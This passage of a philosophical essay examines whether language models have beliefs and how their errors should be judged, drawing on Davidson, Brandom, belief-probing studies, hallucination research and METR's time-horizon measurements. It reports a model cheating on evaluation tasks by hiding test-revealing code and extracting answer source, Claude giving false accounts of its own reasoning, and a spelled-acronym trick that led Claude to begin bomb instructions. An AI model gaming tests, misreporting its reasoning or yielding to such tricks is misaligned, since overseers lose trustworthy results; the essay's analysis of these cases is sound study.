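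The best reply is that a creature can correct a mistake without having the concept of one. If the cat miaows and the dog runs to the maple, something in the dog no longer directs it to the oak. The dog has revised its belief about where the cat is, and it needs no belief about its earlier belief to do so. Bickhard made a similar point about the frog, whose failed expectation can change what it does next. The difficulty about the oldest tree in sight suggests only that our sentences draw finer distinctions than the dog's beliefs do.

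Young children make Davidson's demand harder to accept. In a standard experiment, a child watches a puppet put away some chocolate and leave, and then sees somebody move the chocolate. Most three-year-olds say that the puppet will look in the new place, as if they didn't understand that it could have a false belief. Studies of where infants look suggest that children may understand this earlier, but other researchers have had trouble repeating the results. If three-year-olds do lack the concept of a false belief, Davidson's argument implies that they don't believe the chocolate is in the new place either, though they will go there to get it. Davidson conceded that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between having no thoughts and having them. This concession makes his view more plausible but weakens the case for a strict requirement.

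A chatbot that has given Cusco as the capital of Peru can apologize, explain the mistake and discuss the difference between true and false beliefs. If talking sensibly about error were enough, the chatbot would meet the demand and the dog would not, which is an odd result. Davidson wouldn't have accepted the chatbot so easily, because he thought that speakers get their concept of truth by reacting together to the same objects. The obstacle would then be how the chatbot learned language, since it can already talk about its mistakes.

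### Answering for what one says

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who wrote *Making It Explicit* (1994), sets a different test. Suppose somebody trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a person, but Brandom denies that it knows, or even believes, that anything is red. A person who calls a ball red must also accept that it has a colour and isn't green, and others can ask her how she knows. She might answer that she saw it in daylight. The parrot can't draw such conclusions or give such reasons, so for Brandom its squawk resembles a thermometer's reading.

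Brandom also holds that when people say someone knows something, they treat her as committed to a claim, treat her as entitled to it, and accept it themselves. Knowledge is then partly a matter of how others assess a speaker, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because they can assess her wrongly.

An obvious objection to requiring reasons for knowledge is that infants know things they can't defend. A baby who has watched her mother go into the kitchen crawls there to find her, and it seems strained to say she doesn't know where her mother went until she can give a reason. Similarly, a dog seems to know where it buried a bone. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) notes that researchers now apply cognitive terms to bees, ants and octopuses, which can't give reasons either, and that some have begun to study cognition in bacteria and slime moulds. But this practice can't settle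 the issue, since many people who are sure that dogs know things would hesitate to say the same of slime moulds.

Brandom can answer that the baby reacts intelligently to her surroundings but hasn't yet joined the practice of making claims, and that adults treat her as a knower partly out of courtesy. He does relax his demand for adults. Some people can reliably tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how, and he allows that they know, provided someone else can vouch for their reliability. This seems right, but it makes the baby harder to exclude, since her father can vouch for her. It leaves only the demand that a knower be able to make claims, which is more plausible as a requirement for asserting something than for knowing it.

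Unlike the parrot in the example, a language model can usually infer that a scarlet ball is red, that it isn't green and that it has a colour, and it can give a reason when asked. But there is still Fenoglio's doubt, that nobody can hold the model to its claims, and the reasons it gives may also have nothing to do with why it gave the answer. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants. It might cite an applicant's experience to justify a rejection when the applicant's race had determined it. People sometimes invent reasons too, but researchers can look inside a model to see what influenced the result.

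### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on a language model. One can offer a person a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows, and her choice shows which she thinks more likely. A model can't collect the dollar, and might not care about it. They therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like:

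| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true |
| Coherence | It respects logic and ignores rephrasing | It then marks "Paris is not the capital of France" as false |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state marks truth on different subjects | What marks truths about cities also marks truths about numbers |
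| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | If researchers reverse the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model gives worse advice for a rainy day |

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The accuracy and coherence conditions draw partly on Davidson, who thought we can't make sense of people unless we take most of their beliefs to be true and consistent. But none of the conditions requires a model to understand that it could be mistaken.

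No single condition is enough. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones by a model's internal activity. The probes were right over 80 per cent of the time on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself. Coherence can mislead in a similar way, since what most Westerners believe may also be fairly consistent.

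The accuracy condition looks too strict, because a systematically deceived creature still has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a developer could give a model terrible beliefs by feeding it false texts, and that philosophers might prefer to require only reasonable beliefs. They require truth because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why a model succeeds. They apply the condition only to settled facts that the model should have learned.

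The uniformity condition depends more openly on the observer. Some evidence suggests that a model's internal direction for truth differs between positive and negative sentences about cities, but Herrmann and Levinstein say better methods might find a more complicated pattern that is the same across subjects. The model could then satisfy the condition without having changed. That is reasonable if the test is whether talk of beliefs will help researchers, but the gardener's beliefs don't depend on how well neuroscientists can read her brain. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree, saying that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would in some sense have beliefs.

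### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

One can also test for beliefs without looking inside the machine. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a degree of belief as a hidden number that should explain many different answers at once. If that number is high for the claim that a patient has kidney disease, the model should give a high probability when asked, recommend a test, and accept a bet that the patient has the disease.

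They studied nine models in three settings, with 500 cases in each. In one, the model received the profile of a real patient, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them secretly has the role of werewolf. In the third, it read the description of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. For every case, the model answered sixteen prompts. These are the ones about kidney disease:

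| Prompt | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Give the probability that the patient has the disease | 1 |
| Say how likely this is, on a five-point scale | 1 |
| Choose which of five ranges contains the probability | 1 |
| Decide whether to screen the patient | 1 |
| Screen the patient if the probability is at least, say, 20% | 4 |
| Accept or decline a bet that gains, say, 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not | 4 |
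| Decide, if missing a sick patient costs, say, 4 times as much as screening a healthy one | 4 |

The last three kinds share a threshold of 20 per cent. At that probability, the bet's average gain (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points) equals its average loss (0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points), so a player who cares only about the average should accept the bet above 20 per cent and decline it below. The figures in the last row give the same threshold. The other versions have thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

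Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z, which lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

```
log-odds of "yes" to decision j  =  a  +  b × log-odds of z,     with b > 0

where the log-odds of a probability p is log( p / (1 − p) ),
and a and b can differ from one decision to another.
```

The model must become more likely to answer yes as z rises. Without some such restriction, the test would be worthless, because a single number can encode any set of answers if we can decode it however we like. Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program relies on much the same freedom of interpretation.

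They fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that the model had answered differently and counted how often the prediction put them in the right order. For yes-or-no answers this score is the AUC, a standard measure on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

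Smolin and Wilder's summary gives AUCs above 0.90 for the most capable models, while their more detailed account gives a range of 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions. When Smolin and Wilder left out a whole setting, or one of the three matched kinds of decision, and predicted it from the others, the best models still had AUCs close to 1. In those models, the answer to the plain question about probability accounted for more than 90 per cent of the predictive power. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, as a cautious person might.

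They also tested where the belief comes from by having two models reason about a case five times and give five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So a model, like a doctor, may not have a settled view of a patient until it has reasoned about the case.

This is good evidence that a single number underlies the answers, but a simple device could produce the same evidence in one of the settings. A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk from age and weight, and compared it with the threshold implied by a bet or a set of costs, would get a nearly perfect score on kidney disease. Few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. Success across different settings distinguishes the models from the spreadsheet, which can't play Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder accept that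 a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The test also does not measure knowledge. A model that consistently overestimated everybody's risk would pass, because its answers would agree with one another. Every task involves a single decision about one unknown fact with two possible answers. The authors say future work should find out whether beliefs predict behaviour as well in other tasks.

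### When the context changes

All sixteen prompts give the same information about the patient. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how much a model's apparent beliefs can change when the context does. In the instructions that precede a conversation, they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini then presented itself as Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it stop without strong evidence or trickery. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so they doubt that it was merely following instructions. When the instructions gave a model an obviously fictional role, such as a secret agent under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked.

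Smith and his colleagues accept a view of belief like Dennett's, but they think inferring beliefs from behaviour works less well with language models than with animals. We can usually guess that a dog wants food or safety, so we can often infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody is sure what, if anything, a language model wants, so the same behaviour may fit several combinations of beliefs and goals. Dogs and people also do things besides communicate. We can catch a person in a lie when she acts against what she says, but with a chatbot that only produces text, we can only compare its statements with each other.

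Smolin and Wilder avoid part of this problem by stating the goal in the prompt, for example that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. They do less about the last difficulty, because the "decisions" they study are multiple-choice answers that don't affect whether anyone is screened.

The two studies are compatible, because Gemini could answer coherently as Qwen in one conversation and as Gemini in the next. Chalmers would say that each conversation involves a different subject with its own quasi-beliefs. A belief isn't suspect just because it changes when somebody provides new information. A man who wakes in hospital with no memory and hears the nurse call him Tom will probably believe that his name is Tom. The secret agent is different, because "you can stop roleplaying now" isn't evidence about who anybody is. If those words alone bring back the earlier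 answers, it is more natural to say that the model was playing a part all along. But while the role lasts, its answers may look just like those of a system that believes them.

### Going whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think philosophers should stop being so cautious. They hold that ChatGPT understands language and has beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then connect these to other mental capacities, arguing that answering a question takes knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting involves intending. They conclude that once we admit that ChatGPT answers questions, we have to admit the rest.

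They defend this against two common mistakes. The first is to say that a language model is "just" a text predictor. Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he was just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but it is still valuable. These examples show that the sceptic's inference is invalid. But the bill is an awkward example for them, since it is valuable only because people treat it as money. A sceptic could say that the model's outputs are likewise answers only because people treat them as answers.

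The second mistake is to infer from a model's failures, such as invented references, that it has no mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens who conclude that humans are mindless because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. These comparisons are a good reply to anyone who thinks a few blunders settle the matter, but a pattern of failures might still be evidence that a model had learned a shortcut and not the facts.

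Cappelen and Dever argue that models have evidence that justifies their beliefs, in reply to the objection that models lack justification and so can't know anything. This is more plausible than it may sound. If most books had given Cusco as the capital of Peru, a model would probably give Cusco too. So would a schoolchild who had learned geography from those books, yet we still say that a child who learned from real books knows the capital is Lima.

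The most damaging criticism concerns the observations they start from. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) calls their programme interesting and important, but holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. If so, we can observe that ChatGPT produced the word "Paris", but not that it understood the question. "Paris" is the right answer, but an atlas contains it too. If "answering" means only producing suitable words, it doesn't imply belief. Understanding the question and replying to it may imply belief, but the sceptic won't agree that anybody has observed ChatGPT doing that.

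Cappelen and Dever could say that we observe other people's understanding in the same way, without first proving a theory of mind. They also reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that users are only pretending, partly because users can't stop. That counts against pretence, but people can't stop seeing a familiar optical illusion either, and they don't conclude that the lines really differ in length. We have further reasons to trust our impression that other people understand, including that they have brains and lives like ours. So Cappelen and Dever may be right about what models can do, but their argument needs more support from tests like Smolin and Wilder's than its starting point suggests.

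### What the experiments could settle

If one engineer expects a model to act on the probabilities it reports and another expects its choices to depend on how a question is worded, an experiment can show which engineer is right. Smolin and Wilder have done this for some simple decisions. Researchers could extend the test to models that write software or use tools, whose actions can conflict with their statements. Other experiments could show whether a model has an internal mark for truth, whether it uses that mark, and whether the reasons it gives influenced its answer. They could also show whether its answer about Peru stays correct when the question is reworded, which bears on whether it is right by luck.

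No such result would show whether a believer must understand error or whether a knower must be answerable to others. Davidson and his critics could agree about everything the dog did when it heard the cat in the maple and still disagree about whether it had a belief. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Evidence can still affect such disagreements indirectly. Many people reject Davidson's demand because it would deprive psychologists of a useful way to explain what infants and animals do. If ascribing beliefs to language models proved equally useful across a wide range of tasks, a definition of belief that excluded them would be harder to justify.

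## What counts as an error by a language model

People already count the mistakes of language models, although philosophers haven't settled whether the models have beliefs. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a study of how street lights affect bats. It cites "Marsh and Oduya (2017)", with a plausible title and the name of a real journal. The journal never published such an article, and no Marsh and Oduya ever wrote one together.

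An engineer looking for the fault might find none. The processors multiplied every pair of numbers correctly, and the software did what its programmers had written. In Turing's terms, the answer is an error of conclusion without an error of functioning. The same was true of the vault that opened at midnight, but somebody had typed the wrong hours and could correct them. A language model has no such entry to correct, because training, not a programmer, set the billions of weights that determine its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research on the company's model Claude, acknowledges that the developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

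Kripke's calculator has a program because its designers had one in mind. The developers of a chatbot have in mind how it should behave, but they don't have in mind a program that would produce that behavior. Their intentions can make an answer wrong, but they rarely determine what a particular part of the network should have computed. Dewhurst would blame the designer rather than the machine, but no designer decided that this model should cite Marsh and Oduya. At most, somebody chose training texts and rewards that made such answers likely.

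### Four standards for one citation

One can judge the citation by what training rewarded, what the developer wanted from the chatbot, what the student asked for, or whether it is true.

Most training consists of predicting text that people have written. The network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network more when it gave the actual token a lower probability. This scores predictions of existing text and doesn't score new sentences. But a network that predicts well will make an author, a year and a title likely after a request for a study, because these usually follow such requests in the texts it learned from. By this standard, the invented citation is a good continuation. Later training often rewards answers that people prefer. A rater who didn't look for the article would probably prefer the citation to "I don't know of one", but a rater who did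 look would mark it down.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an article she can read, and it cites one that doesn't exist. The citation fails the student, and it also breaks the developer's rules if they include a written ban on making up sources except in fiction. But if a novelist had asked for a footnote citing an article by an imaginary professor, the same citation would have been correct, and citing a real article would have been a mistake.

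The standards would diverge further if Marsh and Oduya had written the article, but the network had no information about it and produced the citation by chance.

| Standard | A student asks, and no such article exists | A novelist asks for an invented article | A student asks, and by luck the article exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting likely text | right | right | right |
| The developer's rule | wrong | right | wrong |
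| The user's request | wrong | right | right |
| Truth | wrong | false, but nobody wanted a truth | right |

Every entry is a matter of fact once someone has specified the standard. Truth is the standard that depends least on people, since requesting an article can't make it exist. But people's purposes determine whether truth is the standard that matters, as the novelist's request shows. In the last column, the result under the developer's rule differs from the result under truth because part of the rule concerns how the citation came about. To apply that part, someone would have to know something about what happened in the network, and checking the library would not be enough.

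### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Nobody had given it a method for doing sums. The researchers found several paths working in parallel, rather than a memorised answer or the carrying method taught in school. One path makes a rough estimate of the sum, somewhere near 92. Another computes only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

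When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of calculating sums.

The sum is right. The explanation correctly describes how people add, but it is false as a description of what the network had just done. Nobody could have discovered this from the answers alone, so looking inside the network gives researchers a way to check a model's descriptions of itself.

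It doesn't determine what the sum should be. If the rough estimate had been 88, the same two paths would have led to 85, even if no part had broken. Calling 85 wrong means judging the network by whether it adds correctly, though it was not designed to add.

Researchers can also find where a false answer started. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that is on by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a pattern associated with familiar people, which switches the circuit off. The model declines to answer a question about the unknown "Michael Batkin" because the question doesn't activate this pattern. When the researchers activated it artificially, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. The model can also give a false answer without interference if it recognises a name but has no other information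 about the person. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write.

Anthropic calls this a "misfire", which implies that the circuit has a function. If training can give functions to parts of a network, this circuit probably has one. Developers train models not to make things up, and if the circuit survived training because it held back unfounded answers, that is its function. The answer about Karpathy would then involve a malfunctioning part as well as a false sentence. The answer alone could not support this claim, and the claim remains tentative because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, even for short prompts.

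### Kripke's sceptic and the benchmark

Nobody wrote a rule for addition into the network, so it may not follow any rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, compare a model's training texts to the past sums of the woman in Kripke's example, which fit quus as well as plus. A good score on new problems only adds a few more cases to the record. They conclude that ordinary benchmarks can't show that a model has acquired a rule, and propose testing instead for abstraction (replacing particular numbers with variables) and recursion (applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results).

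The abstraction test used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to turn this into the formula (a − b − c) × d. It then has to apply its own formula to a problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is 205 × 17, or $3,485.

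| Model | Solves the second problem directly | Solves it with its own formula | The same, with an extended range of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models look equally good until they have to work from a formula. Even a model that finds the correct formula can get the answer wrong. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 problems, then solved 181 of the partner problems with ordinary numbers but only 90 with numbers from the extended range.

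The recursion test gave the models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and required every intermediate step as well as the sum, with 100 problems at each length. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 to 39 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82 per cent to zero. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of steps. It therefore made 10 errors at that length if only the sum counts, and 76 if the required steps count too.

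Barman and colleagues also trained smaller models on addition. One model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got 76 per cent right within that range and none beyond it. When they added an aid for lining up the columns, it got 92 per cent right within the range, 73 per cent with one or two extra digits and 34 per cent with three or four. They tried several such aids, but accuracy always dropped beyond the training range. They conclude that models haven't really mastered abstraction or recursion.

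People who know how to add also make more mistakes with longer numbers. The paper allows for this, but predicts that the accuracy of a system following a rule will decline gradually rather than collapse. The two larger models in the paper seem to differ in this respect. Suppose an adder knows the rule but slips on about 2 per cent of digits. It will get 90 per cent of five-digit sums right, and 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums. Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent, which is not far below that. For Llama-3.1-70B the same calculation predicts 25 per cent, but the model got none right. Occasional slips could explain Qwen's result, but not easily Llama's.

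Kripke's sceptic could still ask whether a dropped carry is a slip in addition or a correct step in some other function. The experimenters call it a slip because they chose addition as the standard. They measured how reliably the models do what people mean by adding, which is useful to know. But the ten open models they tested were much weaker than the strongest ones available in 2026, and they accept that tools such as a calculator might extend the range.

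Requiring a rule to have a certain form reduces the number of candidate rules. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. It might reverse every list, or it might reverse pairs and leave longer lists alone. Suppose we require that deleting an item before applying the function gives the same result as deleting it afterwards. If the function leaves [2, 4, 3] as it is, deleting the 4 afterwards gives [2, 3], but deleting it beforehand gives [3, 2], which rules out the second possibility. If the function must also ignore what the items are, the single example determines the answer for every list. Lewis and colleagues admit that a sceptic could question the requirements themselves. An engineer who adopts them has chosen a standard, though a much more general one than a list of right answers.

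### When guessing pays

Engineers usually call an answer like the bat citation a *hallucination*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

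Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, when a network learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a network can't work out a birthday it has barely encountered. They prove, roughly, that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training texts appear only once, the network will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage, even if all the texts are true. The proof assumes that the network's probabilities are about right overall, which training to predict text encourages. So predicting text well leads the network to make factual errors. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

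The proof leaves the definition of an error open. People can count any set of plausible sentences as errors, provided that none of them appears in the training texts. The proof then shows how often a network will produce sentences from that set.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and his colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose a penalty, stated in the instructions. Someone first chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1, and then

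```
right answer       +1
"I don't know"      0
wrong answer       −t / (1 − t)
```

If a model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

```
p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)
```

This is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose the model is 60 per cent confident:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
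|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Every row has the same model, question and evidence. If the answer turns out to be false, it is false in every row, but giving it was a mistake only in the last two. In the other rows, giving it was like making a sensible bet and losing. "The model made an error" can therefore mean either that its answer was false or that it shouldn't have answered, and the two kinds of error need different remedies.

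It is less clear who should choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that this harm varies too much between uses for that to be practical. A nurse who asks about a dose needs a higher threshold than someone setting a pub quiz. They think even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it, and that seems right for comparing models. But their explanation of hallucination relies heavily on the tests, and it is developers who decide how far to train their models for tests that reward guessing.

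Some wrong answers have causes other than bad incentives. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP", not letter by letter. A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word and found one D. The model already had all the information it needed, so the remedy was a better method.

### Indifference to truth

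Some philosophers think "hallucination" is the wrong word, because a person who hallucinates misperceives the world, whereas a chatbot that invents an article hasn't perceived anything. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit". Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth because he wants to hide it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter need not deceive us about the facts, but must be trying to deceive us about what he is up to.

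That last condition is a problem because it seems to require intentions. Hicks and his colleagues respond by separating "hard" bullshit from "soft". As *Machine Bullshit* (2025) explains the distinction, the hard kind involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, and the soft kind involves only indifference to truth. In a published *Correction* (2024), Hicks and his colleagues say they aren't confident that chatbots have any intentions at all. They are more confident that chatbots produce soft bullshit. They argue that chatbots can't be concerned with truth, and that people designed them to produce text that merely looks like the work of someone who is.

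This fits the bat citation well. It also explains why a true answer from the same chatbot deserves some suspicion, since the chatbot may have produced it in the same way. But if all the chatbot's output is bullshit, nobody can use the label to pick out the wrong answers. To judge the citation, the student still has to check whether the article exists.

Anthropic's research suggests that this indifference to truth varies. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in the network. When another required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. Anthropic applies Frankfurt's term "bullshit" only to the cosine answer. Hicks could reply that the network is indifferent to truth in both cases. That may be so, but the square root answer depends on the number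 in the question in the way a correct method requires, and the cosine answer apparently doesn't. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know that difference more than they need a single word for both cases.

The indifference may also depend on training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) blames the stage at which people rate a model's answers, arguing that the ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". This is too strong, because raters can check facts, and Kalai and his colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces common misconceptions. But *Machine Bullshit* proposes an index of indifference to truth and reports that it rises with this kind of training, as does the number of true but misleading statements. Both findings could be right, since a model might repeat fewer popular myths and still tell users what they want to hear more often. If training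 can raise the index, it can presumably also lower it, so indifference isn't inherent to language models.

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) makes a more radical objection, that calling an output a hallucination is a subjective judgement a person makes after the event. The network does produce true and false sentences by the same general process, and somebody has to check them. But that doesn't make the judgement subjective in the sense that matters here, because two librarians who disagree about whether the journal published the article can look it up and find out which of them is wrong.

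### One test and three scores

The choice of standard can change a measurement by more than a factor of twenty. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a figure called the *50% time horizon*. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert would take over each of a set of tasks, records which tasks the model completes, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the expert's time. The chance falls as the tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which it reaches 50 per cent. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out.

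In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task rules out. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

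| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its tasks are unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, and discarding the attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks. (OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

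Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Those changes came from using different tasks, whereas the figures for Sol differ even though the model did the same things on the same tasks.

Which figure to use depends on what one wants to know. A company that wants software written honestly should count cheating as failure, since it can't use a program that merely fools the tests. Someone who wants to know what Sol *could* do may find 11.3 hours too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol gets results past the scoring program. Like the robot hand that blocked the camera, Sol can score well without achieving the purpose of the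 task. Whether Sol extracted the source code is a fact that doesn't depend on how the attempt is scored, but people have to decide whether extracting it made the attempt a failure.

### Taking an answer back

Suppose the student replies that she can't find the article, and the chatbot apologises and withdraws the reference. The chatbot may seem to have checked its answer against a standard of its own.

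The apology is weak evidence of that. People often apologise when challenged, and a model trained on their conversations may do the same whether or not it was wrong. Anthropic found that Claude, when given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the suggested answer. A chatbot so easily influenced might also withdraw a reference to a real article. One could test this by challenging both true and false answers. If the chatbot withdrew both equally often, its withdrawals would not indicate which answers were wrong.

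A chatbot that searched the journal's index and withdrew only the articles it couldn't find there would do better. It would be applying a standard, though one that came from its developers. The circuit that counts 1s in a received letter also applies a standard that came from people. But a child learns from a teacher how to check her sums, and the standard becomes hers, so the origin of the chatbot's standard doesn't determine whether it is the chatbot's own.

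Researchers at Anthropic got Claude to spell out "bomb" from the first letters of four words, and it began to give instructions for making one. It finished the sentence, then refused to continue. When the researchers traced the network's activity, they found that it had registered the danger earlier, but patterns that favour finishing a sentence grammatically had kept it going to the full stop. So the conflict was in the network before the refusal appeared, and it affected what the model did next. That is much of what Bickhard wanted when he asked for errors that a system can detect for itself.

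Bickhard also wanted the standard to matter to the system. A frog that keeps swallowing lead will die, but nothing happens to a model that keeps inventing articles unless its developers step in. If they had trained it to withdraw real articles and defend invented ones, it would have done so just as readily, and only people would have had reason to object. A model can therefore have a standard, in the sense that it regularly applies one, while its errors are errors only relative to what people want. This would change if models had beliefs, because a false belief is mistaken whatever training produced it.

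### What people are entitled to expect

Courts have to decide cases without agreement on these questions. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that go on the market after that date. The previous directive, from 1985, will still cover older products.

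Under this test, whether software is defective depends on what people are entitled to expect, not on whether it did what its programmers wrote or whether anyone can find a broken part. The directive's preamble refers to the public at large, so neither a reckless user nor an over-optimistic developer can set the standard alone. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and the effect of any ability to go on learning after its sale. A warning that answers may be wrong would count as part of the presentation, but under the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

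The student with the invented article would get no compensation under this directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost time. A patient who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would have a better but uncertain case. The preamble says that information is not a product, so the maker could argue that the software worked and only the information was bad. The patient could answer that the software's purpose was to produce that information. A court would then have to decide whether a false sentence can be a defect in the machine that produced it.
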